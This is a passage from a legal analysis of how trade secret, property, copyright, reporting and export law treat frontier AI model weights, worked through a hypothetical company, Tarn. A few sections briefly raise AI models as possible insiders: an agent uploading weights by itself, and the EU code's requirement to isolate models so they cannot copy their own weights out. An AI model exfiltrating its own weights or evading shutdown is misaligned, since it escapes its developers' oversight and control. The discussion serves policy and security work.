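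The use of stolen weights could be easier or harder to prove, depending on what a rival did with them. If the rival ran the weights unchanged, its model would behave like the original, and a watermark might confirm the match. There would be much less evidence if it used them only to generate training data for its own model.

### If Tarn's engineer copied the weights

Suppose Tarn's engineer, who is allowed to read the weights to convert them, uploads a complete copy to a private account. He tells nobody, and Tarn's model keeps running. The table shows how each rule applies to him.

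| Rule | What seems clear | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Larceny | He would commit it by taking one of Tarn's drives | Whether a copy that Tarn never held can be taken from its possession |
| National Stolen Property Act | In the Second Circuit, uploading code is not moving stolen goods | Whether appeals courts elsewhere would treat weights the same way |
| Federal computer fraud | He had permission to open the file, so the charge would probably fail | How it applies to an administrator who gives herself permission |
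| New York's law on secret scientific material | A copy on a drive is tangible, and keeping it for good is appropriation | Whether weights are secret scientific material |
| Federal trade secret law | Copying and uploading are covered, and Tarn need not lose the original | How the law applies to weights, unreleased models and some motives |
| Employment contract | He breaks it if it forbids him to take copies away | Little, though a court cannot order back a copy it does not know about |

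Trade secret law is the strongest of these for Tarn. Ding's convictions suggest that the engineer's permission to read the file would not be much of a defence. But the engineer makes copies every day as part of his job, so Tarn should be able to point to a rule about where they may go. Goldman's rule let programmers check out code to work on but required them to keep it on the bank's network.

Weights clearly fit the federal definition of a trade secret because they are technical information, they are expensive to produce, and a competitor could profit from them. But neither Ding's trial nor the published rulings about Li depended on weights, so defendants can still argue that weights don't qualify. One argument is that Tarn sells the use of its model, and customers can partly reproduce the model through distillation. This argument is less persuasive because distillation gives a competitor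 an imitation rather than the same model.

Since 2012, it has been enough for a secret to relate to a product or service that its owner uses or intends to use in commerce. An early checkpoint of an unreleased model that Tarn plans to sell should therefore qualify. A model that Tarn built only for safety research and never meant to offer to anyone is a less clear case, although Tarn could argue that the research supports the products it sells.

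The engineer's motive may be the hardest element to prove. Aleynikov told the FBI that he wanted to look over his files as a former student might reread a paper, but his new job and the code he uploaded for Teza made this hard to believe. Tarn's engineer has no new job and no buyer. If he says he kept the weights as a souvenir, or to preserve a model he thought Tarn would delete, prosecutors would need other evidence that he intended someone to profit. A civil suit would be easier for Tarn, because acquiring a secret by improper means can be enough under federal law. California courts are stricter under state law and do not treat possession alone as misappropriation.

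Tarn also has to show that the engineer copied the files. Goldman and xAI used logs to trace the copying to a particular computer or account. If Tarn's coding agent still worked under the engineer's account, as it once did, the logs might not show whether the engineer stole the files or the agent uploaded them by itself. The engineer could blame the agent, truthfully or not, and a jury would have to be sure he was lying to convict him. Giving each agent its own account therefore makes it easier to prove who copied the files, as well as improving security.

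While the copy stays in the private account, the weights are still Tarn's trade secret, and a court can order the engineer to surrender the copy. If he posts the file publicly, he remains liable for what he did, but the weights may soon be too widely known to count as a trade secret. Tarn could then sue him for damages he could never pay, but it would have little or no trade secret claim against people who innocently downloaded the file.

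## Control of digital assets in property law, and the Getty Images case

Trade secret law would be little use to Tarn once its weights were public. A property right could be more durable, because the owner of a stolen painting can usually demand it back from whoever has it. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a computer file can be owned in this way. Since 2022, lawmakers have largely settled the question for crypto-tokens such as bitcoin by defining what it means to control a digital asset.

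### The definition of control

UNIDROIT is an intergovernmental organisation in Rome that drafts model rules for private law. It adopted its Principles on Digital Assets and Private Law in 2023, and they bind nobody until a state puts them into its own law. Under Principle 6, a person controls a digital asset if the asset, or the system it runs on, gives that person:

- the ability to obtain substantially all the benefit from the asset;
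- the exclusive ability to prevent others from obtaining substantially all of that benefit;
- the exclusive ability to transfer these abilities to someone else.

An early draft by UNIDROIT (2022) already contained all three abilities. The ability to benefit doesn't have to be exclusive, so a holder can let other people enjoy the asset as long as she can stop them. The final text also requires that the asset or system let the holder identify herself as the person with these abilities, which she can do with a cryptographic key instead of a name.

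The American equivalent is section 12-105 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on commercial transactions that US states enact with small changes. The Kentucky Legislature's *Control of controllable electronic record* gives a person control of a record if she has the power to take substantially all the benefit from it, and the exclusive power to keep others from doing so and to transfer control. The New York State Senate's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record* has the same general rule.

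Bitcoin illustrates the definition. Suppose Anna holds one bitcoin. She can spend it by signing a message with her private key, so she has the benefit. The network rejects messages signed with any other key, so she can exclude everyone else. When she sends the bitcoin to Ben, he can spend it with his key and she can no longer spend it with hers. IICLE's *Corporate and Commercial Flashpoints June 2025* (2025), an American guide for practising lawyers, says that a transfer must end the sender's power to use the record.

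Both texts cover only things that someone could control in this way. Hideki (2024), in *UNIDROIT Principles on Digital Assets and Private Law*, explains that information in an electronic medium is an electronic record, but only a record that someone can control is a "digital asset". A court therefore has to decide whether a record can be controlled before it decides who controls it.

Exclusion can help a victim of theft. In its March draft for the working group, UNIDROIT (2023) covers innocent acquisition in Principle 8, and the American code has a similar rule. Someone who pays for a stolen token, obtains control of it and knows of no competing claim can generally keep it. This makes tokens easier to trade but harms the victim. If weights fall outside both texts, a buyer of Tarn's stolen weights cannot rely on either rule.

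### Control shared among several people

Two people often have to approve a transfer of a valuable token, and it would be odd if neither of them controlled the token. Principle 6 relaxes the exclusivity requirement if the person in control has agreed to share an ability or has knowingly tolerated the sharing, or if the system itself limits or changes the asset.

Section 12-105 similarly treats a power as exclusive even when several people share it, with two exceptions. A person does not have exclusive power if she needs the cooperation of someone who can act without her, or of the person who transferred the asset to her.

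Suppose Tarn's administrator and its finance director must both sign before a token can move. Each has control under the American rule. If the director could also move the token alone, only he would have control. If Tarn sold the token but still had to sign any later transfer, the buyer would not have control, because Tarn could block her.

Under the code, Tarn can also have control through its administrator if she has control and acknowledges that she holds it on Tarn's behalf. This resembles the old rule that a master kept possession of the silver in his butler's care.

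A claimant would find it almost impossible to prove that nobody else had copied her key. Under section 12-105, a court therefore presumes that her powers are exclusive once she shows that she has them, and UNIDROIT's Principle 7 relieves her of the same burden. A presumption helps courts decide lawsuits, but Tarn's security team would still have to look for hidden copies.

### Why English law treats tokens and files differently

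English law traditionally divided personal property into things in possession, which are physical objects, and things in action, which are rights, such as a debt, that a person can enforce only by going to court. In 1885 a judge declared that there was no third class. A bitcoin fits neither class, because nobody can physically hold it and there is no debtor to sue. English judges have nevertheless treated bitcoin as property since 2019.

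The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, published its main report on the problem in 2023. It considered whether a digital thing exists independently of particular people and the legal system, and above all whether it is rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of it prevents others from using it at the same time. An ordinary file, such as a set of weights, is not rivalrous, because several people can each use a copy. A bitcoin's data is just as easy to copy, but copying it does not give anyone a second bitcoin, because the network lets only one person spend each coin.

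The Commission also thought that copyright, confidentiality and contract law were better suited to files. These laws already restrict what people may do with files, and they contain limits and exceptions that lawmakers developed over a long time. A general property right in a file could become a property right in the information it contains, without those exceptions.

Parliament responded with the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which came into force that December. Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Report on Control of Digital Assets* quotes the Act's main provision, under which a thing is "not prevented from being the object of personal property rights" merely because it belongs to neither traditional class. The Act removes only that objection, so courts still have to decide which digital things qualify, how people acquire and lose them, and what remedies an owner has.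 Because of the word "merely", a judge could still reject Tarn's claim to its weights on another ground, such as the ease of copying them.

The Act doesn't define control either. The Law Commission left that to judges, with help from experts, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal specialists, has since published a report on it. Mondaq explains that property depends on being able to give people access to a thing or exclude them from it. Older law described that ability as possession, and control is the equivalent for things that nobody can physically hold.

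### A weights file, a copyable key and a sealed key

No court appears to have applied these definitions to model weights or to the keys that protect them, so the following application of the UNIDROIT and American tests is analysis rather than case law.

Tarn clearly gets the benefit of its weights, since it can run the model and sell the answers. It is harder to show that Tarn can exclude others from them. Both texts require that power to come from the record or from the system that stores it. Tarn's servers let it shut people out of the copy stored there, but give it no power over copies elsewhere, and a second copy provides all the model's abilities.

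Tarn could answer that each stored file is a separate record, so a copy on someone else's drive does not affect who controls this one. That is a reasonable reading of "record", but it does not solve the problem of transfer. If Tarn sends the file to a buyer, Tarn still has it. Tarn can promise to delete its copy, but the deletion is a separate act that the buyer cannot verify. When Anna transfers bitcoin to Ben, by contrast, the network ensures that she loses it as part of the transfer. The weights therefore seem to fail the test even when only one copy exists.

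Encryption lets Tarn guard a short key instead of a terabyte of weights, but the key is even easier to copy. A common key length is 256 bits, or 32 bytes. A key of that size would pass through RAND's egress limit in under a second, and an employee could write it on a piece of paper. Tarn cannot transfer the key exclusively either, because it would still know the key after telling the buyer.

Anna's bitcoin key is just as easy to copy, but her bitcoin passes the test. If a thief copies her key, whichever of them spends the coin first leaves the other with nothing, so the coin is the asset and the key is only the means of controlling it. By contrast, two people who have Tarn's key and the encrypted file can both open the file as often as they like. Tarn can encrypt its weights again with a new key, but a thief who saved the old file and key can still use them.

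The two texts may differ on theft. Under Principle 6, sharing is allowed only if the person in control accepted it, so a secret theft of Anna's key would end her exclusive ability. Section 12-105 allows sharing without mentioning consent, so read literally, it could leave Anna and the thief both in control until one of them moved the coin. That would not make the thief the owner, because control and ownership are separate.

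Now suppose Tarn uses a hardware security module, a device that creates a key inside itself and uses it on command without releasing it. Whoever commands the device can decrypt the weights. If the manufacturer built the device properly and nobody breaks it open, no second copy of the key exists. Tarn can sell the device, and once the buyer changes the passwords, Tarn can no longer use the key. Exclusivity may therefore hold for this key, but it depends on the passwords, which people can copy.

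But the sealed key may not be a record at all. IICLE notes that the American code defines a record as information that is "retrievable in perceivable form", and the device is designed to stop anyone from retrieving the key. UNIDROIT's definition of an electronic record also requires that the information be retrievable. The feature that makes the key exclusive could therefore put it outside both definitions. This might not matter to Tarn, because it owns the device as a physical object and can sue anyone who takes it.

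Even perfect control of the key gives Tarn exclusive control of the model only if nobody has a decrypted copy. Keeping the key on a single device is also risky, because if the device broke, Tarn could not open its own encrypted file. Many companies would back up the key on a second device, and would then have to control both.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

English judges have not yet decided whether a developer owns its weights as property. In November 2025, however, the High Court decided whether someone could possess or import weights under a copyright statute. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had brought the case in 2023 against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

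Stability had trained the model on images collected from the web, including some of Getty's, using Amazon's computers outside the United Kingdom. Getty abandoned its claim about the training by the end of the trial. Its remaining copyright claim concerned the finished model. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 forbids people to import, possess in the course of business or distribute an "article" that they know, or have reason to believe, is an infringing copy. An article made abroad can be an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright.

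Stability argued that only a physical object could be an article, and that nobody can possess information. It relied on a 2014 case in which a company that managed a publisher's database refused to hand over the data until the publisher paid the company's fees. The Court of Appeal held that the company could not keep the data as security, because the common law does not recognise possession of something intangible.

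Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument. The 1988 Act defines copying to include electronic storage in any medium, and she thought it would make little sense to protect authors against electronic copying but not against later dealings in those copies. The database case concerned common law claims, not the meaning of possession in this Act. A copy stored in the cloud could therefore be an article.

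She wrongly treated cloud storage as having no physical form, although files in the cloud are stored on drives in a data centre. In Aleynikov's case, New York's highest court relied on this physical storage to find that a copy was tangible. Smith's result does not depend on the mistake, since she held that an article need not be tangible.

She also decided what would count as importing a model. Stability had put versions of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face, and people in the United Kingdom had downloaded them, perhaps millions of times. If the model had been an infringing copy, those downloads would have been imports. Customers of DreamStudio, Stability's online service, did not import the model, because it stayed on foreign servers and they received only images. People who downloaded the model had read access to it, while DreamStudio customers had only use access.

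Getty lost because Smith held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point. In an earlier case, a memory chip that held part of a computer game for a fraction of a second was an infringing copy only during that time. By contrast, Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained any of Getty's photographs, although training had repeatedly exposed the weights to them.

An expert witness supported this with a comparison of sizes. The full set of training images took up about 220 terabytes, and the weights of an early version of the model 3.44 gigabytes:

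220,000 gigabytes ÷ 3.44 gigabytes = about 64,000

The weights could not have stored all the images, though they may have stored a few. Experts on both sides agreed that the model could sometimes produce a nearly identical version of a training image. Getty did not allege that this had happened with its own photographs. It argued that copying during training was enough to support its claim, whatever the finished weights contained.

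A week later, the Munich Regional Court reached a different result in a case against OpenAI. GEMA, which manages music rights, had sued after OpenAI's chatbot reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs. The court held that the lyrics were present in the model's weights and that this was itself a form of copying. A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann had similarly argued in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) that if a user can get a memorised work out of a model, the model contains a copy of it. Smith's ruling is compatible with much of this, because she had no evidence of memorised photographs.

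In the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), dated 16 December, Smith allowed Getty to appeal on all its copyright grounds, calling the point novel and important for AI models and other software. She refused Stability permission to appeal against Getty's limited success on trade marks, which concerned imitation Getty watermarks in some of the model's images. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* says a key question for the appeal is whether a model must store an actual copy of a work to be an infringing copy.

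The case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* said Getty would argue its appeal that week, and no decision has been widely reported since.

If Getty wins, the 1988 Act could give copyright owners some power over the weights. A court can order a business to hand over infringing copies in its "possession, custody or control". Such an order would achieve little for Stable Diffusion, because Stability has retired the models in dispute and many people have downloaded them. It would matter more to a developer that kept the only copies of its weights on British servers. A developer that served British customers from abroad would be safer if the finding about DreamStudio stood.

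### Whether weights are property at all

The developer might also own copyright in the weights. Meta assumed so when it sent takedown notices about LLaMA. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue that copyright largely does not protect model weights. American copyright requires a human author, and although engineers choose the data, the architecture and the training method, nobody chooses the value of any particular weight.

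If Henderson and Lemley are right, many licences for model weights depend mainly on contract law, which would not help Meta much against someone who downloaded LLaMA from the torrent and never agreed to Meta's terms.

A developer can reply that its engineers' choices shape the weights as a whole, much as a photographer is the author of a picture without placing every grain. The comparison is imperfect because a photographer can usually foresee the picture much better than an engineer can foresee a trillion numbers. In Britain, the developer can also cite the 1988 Act, which protects some works that a computer generates without a human author and gives the copyright to whoever made the necessary arrangements. Whether weights are the right kind of work remains untested.

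Other lawyers would give the owner a right in the file itself, separate from any copyright in its contents. Johan David Michels and Christopher Millard argued for this under English law in *The New Things* (2022). New Zealand's Supreme Court had already accepted a version of it in 2015, after a man copied security footage of an England rugby player from a bar's computer system and tried to sell it. A lower court had called the footage mere information, but the Supreme Court held that the digital files were property under the country's computer crime law, even though the bar's system still had the recording.

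New York's highest court had reached a related result in 2007. An insurance company took back a computer it had leased to one of its agents, who lost access to the customer records and personal files stored on it. The court held that he could sue for conversion, the civil claim for wrongly taking or withholding someone's property, even though the records were electronic.

These cases help Tarn more against deletion than against copying. If the administrator locked Tarn out of its only copy of the weights, Tarn would have lost the use of a particular file, as the insurance agent had. If the engineer made a new copy on his own drive, Tarn's property right in the original file would not necessarily extend to the copy. Tarn would need a right in the information itself, a kind of right the Law Commission was wary of creating. The New Zealand decision goes furthest in protecting Tarn, but it interpreted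 a criminal statute with a broad definition of property.

The question could also arise without wrongdoing, for example if the firm that hosts Tarn's model goes bankrupt and its creditors want to sell the machines. UNIDROIT's Principles generally protect customers' digital assets from a failed custodian's creditors, but Tarn's weights probably don't qualify as digital assets. Tarn has its own copy, so it needs the host's files erased before the sale rather than returned, but its contract is with a company that may have no staff left to erase them.

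## Legal duties over weights from Executive Order 14110 to SB 53 and the EU code

Property law might help Tarn recover its weights, but it does not require Tarn to guard them or report a missing copy. Since 2023, American and European lawmakers have drafted rules that create such duties. Several organisations may hold the same file at once, so each rule has to identify who is responsible for it, and the drafters have used different terms for the responsible party.

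### "Ownership and possession" in Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health (Federal Register, 2023). These companies had to report "the ownership and possession of the model weights" and the measures they took to protect the weights.

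A separate duty applied to companies and individuals that "acquire, develop, or possess" a large computing cluster, who had to report where it was and how powerful it was. Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster at the threshold would take about 12 days to train a model at the threshold:

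10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days

The order defined "model weight" but not "ownership" or "possession". Including both terms was useful because the company that owns a model and the company that holds a copy are often different. But Tarn could reasonably have answered that it alone possessed its weights because its host only had custody of them, and the government would not have learned where the copies were.

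In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a detailed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter of any training run above the threshold, including runs planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent them questions, some about the ownership and possession of weights, and they would have had 30 days to answer.

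The proposal dropped the requirement that a cluster's machines be in a single data centre, and it covered anyone "coming into possession" of a cluster. It defined "company" and "training" but still did not define "possession". If Tarn rented a cluster for three years, Tarn, the cluster's host or both might have come into possession of it. BIS expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, so it could probably have settled such doubts by asking the companies.

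A more serious gap was that only a training run or a cluster triggered the duty to notify, so someone who obtained finished weights without training anything would not have had to report holding them. BIS could ask a developer who else possessed its weights, but the developer could only name the holders it knew about.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had adopted the rule. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 revived some of the earlier order's tasks. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the new order's oversight of advanced models as voluntary, without licensing or approval before release.

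### Models "controlled by a developer" in SB 1047

In August 2024, California's legislature passed *SB 1047*, a much more demanding bill. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model, or using it for more than training and evaluation, if it carried an unreasonable risk of enabling critical harm. Before training began, a developer would also have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and operation of any covered model, or derivative of it, "controlled by a developer".

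The limit kept the law from requiring something developers could not do. Meta, for example, could not have shut down LLaMA on the computers of everyone who had downloaded the torrent, and a law requiring that ability would in effect have banned open release. But the limit also excluded escaped copies from the shutdown duty, although they may be more dangerous than copies on the developer's servers.

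The bill did not define "controlled", so it was unclear whether a developer controlled copies hosted by others. Anthropic has told courts that it cannot switch off Claude Gov on classified networks, so it presumably would not have controlled those copies. It is harder to say whether a developer controls a copy when its contract lets it order the host to stop the model, because the order works only if the host obeys. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

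### California's rule on unreleased weights

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Its duties fall on the "frontier developer", the person who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. This definition is easier to apply than one based on "possession" or "control", because usually only one company trained a model, even if several hold it.

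A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, its approach to securing "unreleased model weights" from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Because this wording covers a host's technician whether they are internal or external, it avoids the dispute between Oliver Habryka and Holden Karnofsky over who is an insider.

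SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework but does not prescribe particular security measures. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. A developer that commits to little in its framework therefore has few security obligations to enforce. It can also weaken a commitment if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days, and it may redact details to protect its cybersecurity.

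The word "unreleased" is ambiguous for a model like Claude, which Anthropic sells access to without publishing the weights. It could describe the weights, in which case the rule protects them for as long as they stay secret, or the model, in which case protection ends when sales begin. The first reading seems better because losing the weights is no less dangerous once the model is on sale.

SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The definition includes "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury", so theft alone does not qualify. A developer must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. METR's *Frontier AI Regulations* lists an incident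 posing such a risk as a separate type, but under the statute the 24-hour deadline applies only if the event already qualifies as a critical safety incident. If a thief was preparing to use stolen weights in an attack, the developer might have no duty to report the theft until someone was hurt.

The act's whistleblower provisions define such incidents more broadly, to include those that cause only property damage or loss. They protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of these incidents. If one of Tarn's security staff reasonably believed that a missing copy posed a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, she could tell the attorney general, and Tarn could not lawfully punish her for it. An engineer without those responsibilities would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

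Outsiders have little evidence of how well SB 53 is working. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymised summaries until 2027.

### New York's broader rule and its replacement

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally went further. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* quotes the Act's list of reportable events, which included "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape of the model weights". An event was reportable only if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but the harm itself did not have to have occurred. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* said that companies would have to disclose the theft of a dangerous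 model.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that the legislature would make the following year. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals and replaces the original provisions. It adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, including the requirement of death or bodily injury. The act therefore no longer includes a duty to report every theft or escape of weights. LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* dates the final enactment of the Senate version to 27 March 2026.

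The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California law*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Some differences from California remain. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and the time can start when they have enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. They must describe "in detail" how they handle the security of unreleased weights, while California requires them to describe how they approach it. They must also file a statement naming their main owners, and renew it every two years or "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred".

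The act does not define ownership of a model. If Tarn sold its entire business, the buyer would clearly have to file a new statement. It is unclear whether ownership would pass if Tarn sold a rival a complete copy of the weights, with permission to use them in any way, and kept its own copy.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places its duties on the "provider", broadly the company that develops a model and puts it on the European market under its own name. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act's Recital 115, which explains this duty, mentions "accidental model leakage, unauthorised releases" and model theft, and suggests securing weights, algorithms and servers.

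The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means. The code's chapter on safety and security applies to models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such risk.

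Signatories to the EU code must keep a secure register of every device and location where weights are stored. The code is the only one of these rules that requires a company to track its copies. Signatories must also encrypt stored weights, limit who can access them, and set up alerts for copying to devices the company does not manage. These duties last until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

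The code's insider measures include background checks on employees and contractors who have read or write access to unreleased weights, or might reasonably obtain it. The checks also cover people with access to the systems that manage permissions, so Tarn's administrator would need one even though she has no permission to read the weights. Under the code, companies should also treat a model as a possible insider and isolate it so that it cannot copy its own weights out.

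A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. As open models improve, this exemption might let a company lawfully relax its protection of a model that was at the frontier a year earlier. The *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a developer's plan that uses the same exemption, combines encryption with limits on unmonitored internal access and measures against insider threats.

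The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines could be far larger than those either state can impose for a single violation.

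### Two unauthorised copies at Tarn

Suppose Tarn meets every threshold and has signed the EU code. Its engineer, who is allowed to read the weights, makes an extra copy without permission and leaves it in a forgotten folder on one of Tarn's servers. Separately, Tarn gives a contractor a copy for evaluation, and one of the contractor's staff takes it home. Nobody is hurt in either case.

| Rule | Engineer's copy on Tarn's server | Contractor's copy outside Tarn |
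|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 and the 2024 proposal (revoked) | Tarn would have described its security to BIS, but not necessarily this copy | Tarn might have had to name the contractor when BIS asked who possessed the weights |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Tarn would have needed the ability to stop the copy if it was running | Tarn would have had no duty to stop a copy it did not control |
| SB 53 | Tarn must follow its own framework, with no duty to report | The same |
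| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same as SB 53 | The same as SB 53 |
| EU code | Tarn should have the copy on its register, and probably need not report it | Tarn would probably have to report it within five days |

The EU code's five-day limit applies to serious cybersecurity breaches, explicitly including the exfiltration of weights. Tarn would report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The engineer's copy has not left the company, so it is unlikely to qualify.

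SB 53 covers unauthorised "modification or transfer" of weights. The engineer copied a file from one company folder to another, which does not modify it, and whether this counts as a transfer is debatable. Even if it does, Tarn breaks the law only if it failed to follow its framework. If Tarn had promised two-party authorisation for every new copy and the engineer found a way around it, a court would have to decide whether Tarn had broken its promise or had kept it and been deceived.

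SB 1047's shutdown duty would have had little effect on the same copy, because a stored file is not operating and Tarn could have left it in place while stopping every running model.

California and New York both exclude access given mainly for development or evaluation from their definitions of deployment. The copy Tarn shared with its contractor for evaluation would therefore remain "unreleased" in both states, so Tarn's framework should cover the contractor as an external party.

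If someone later used the contractor's copy to injure people, Tarn would have to report the incident in both states once it discovered the connection. The contractor would not have to report it, because it did not train the model, though anyone may report an incident voluntarily. The RAISE Act lets a large developer argue that another party was responsible for the harm. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes this as letting companies separate what they controlled from what a third party controlled. Tarn could blame the contractor for the leak, but it would still have to report the incident.

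SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, which can exempt copies held by the US government. If such a contract barred OpenAI from disclosing a breach at Los Alamos, California could not require the company to report it.

### Checkpoints and internal models

The American rules also apply to models that are not on sale. Order 14110 covered models still in training, and SB 1047 covered training and much of the later internal use. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover any model above the compute threshold. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in internal use.

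The EU's duties depend on whether a company places a model on the market, so a model that it uses only for its own research may fall outside them. However, internal use can count as placing a model on the market if the model is essential to a service the company sells. A company that keeps its strongest model to itself, as the SL5 draft predicts some will, could therefore have clearer duties in California than in Europe.

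A checkpoint's legal status can depend on when it was saved. Suppose Tarn trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations at a steady rate over 100 days. The run passes the EU's threshold on day 5 and the American states' threshold on day 50. California defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a stolen checkpoint from day 49 is arguably not a frontier model, even though Tarn became a frontier developer when it started the run and the thief could continue the training.

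Tarn could not sensibly use weaker security for the first 49 days, since the same machines hold the later checkpoints. The gap matters more for old files in an archive. Recital 115 addresses it better because it covers protection "along the entire model lifecycle", where appropriate. For a model that Tarn intends to sell in Europe, this would naturally include checkpoints from the training run.

### Whether the law should define control

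SB 53 uses "control" for one company's power over another and for a developer's power over a model's behaviour, but never for power over weights. It defines neither use. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) criticise state laws for relying on concepts that are hard to define precisely, such as "loss of control" and "deception". They note that California, New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents identically, and that three of the four categories require actual harm.

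Arnold and Llerena give the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 as an example of an incident that they think OpenAI was arguably not obliged to report. The only category of reportable incident that might have applied requires deception of the developer and evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk, and investigators often cannot establish these without the information a report would provide. Arnold and Llerena would make model theft and loss of control reportable even when no harm results.

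There is a good case for leaving some terms open, because a fixed definition can exclude what lawmakers want to cover. If Order 14110 had borrowed UNIDROIT's test for control of a digital asset, companies could have argued that nobody possessed any weights, since weights seem to fail that test. If a definition depended on who holds the decryption key, a company could avoid coverage by giving the key to someone else. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 raises the broader concern that premature safeguards could stifle innovation, and cites a warning that measures based on limited evidence may be ineffective.

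Arnold and Llerena also want flexibility, but they recommend giving it to a regulator, through a narrow power to revise what companies must report as the technology changes. The RAISE Act gives New York's new AI office a similar power, which it might use to restore some of the reporting that the amendment removed. California's technology department will instead recommend annual updates, starting by January 2027, to three definitions that determine which models and developers the state's law covers. None of these definitions concerns access to weights.

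Lawmakers could also avoid much of the difficulty by asking for facts instead of legal conclusions. Tarn might argue for months about whether its host "possesses" the weights, but it could quickly list the machines that hold a copy, the people who can read it and the holder of each key. The EU code's register already requires the list of machines.

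## The June 2026 export order and Anthropic's foreign employees

Under US export law, a company may have to know the nationality of everyone who receives its model weights. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could receive either of its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, and no court has decided whether it was lawful.

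### Exports that never leave the country

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian goods, software and technology that could also serve military or intelligence purposes. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner. It also counts "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which the regulations call a "deemed export" and treat as an export to that person's own country. The deemed-export rule covers source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs.

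The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016) defines a release as either a foreign person inspecting something in a way that reveals technology or source code, or someone passing it on in conversation or writing. If Tarn's engineer described a controlled method to a Canadian colleague over lunch in California, he would have exported it to Canada. The conversation would be legal unless the regulations required a licence to export that method to Canada.

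The term "foreign person" in the deemed-export rule excludes permanent residents of the United States and naturalised citizens, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* guidance. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* also excludes people protected under immigration law, such as refugees. If someone has ties to two foreign countries, their most recent citizenship or permanent residency normally determines which country applies. An engineer who was born in India and later became a Canadian citizen would therefore be treated as Canadian.

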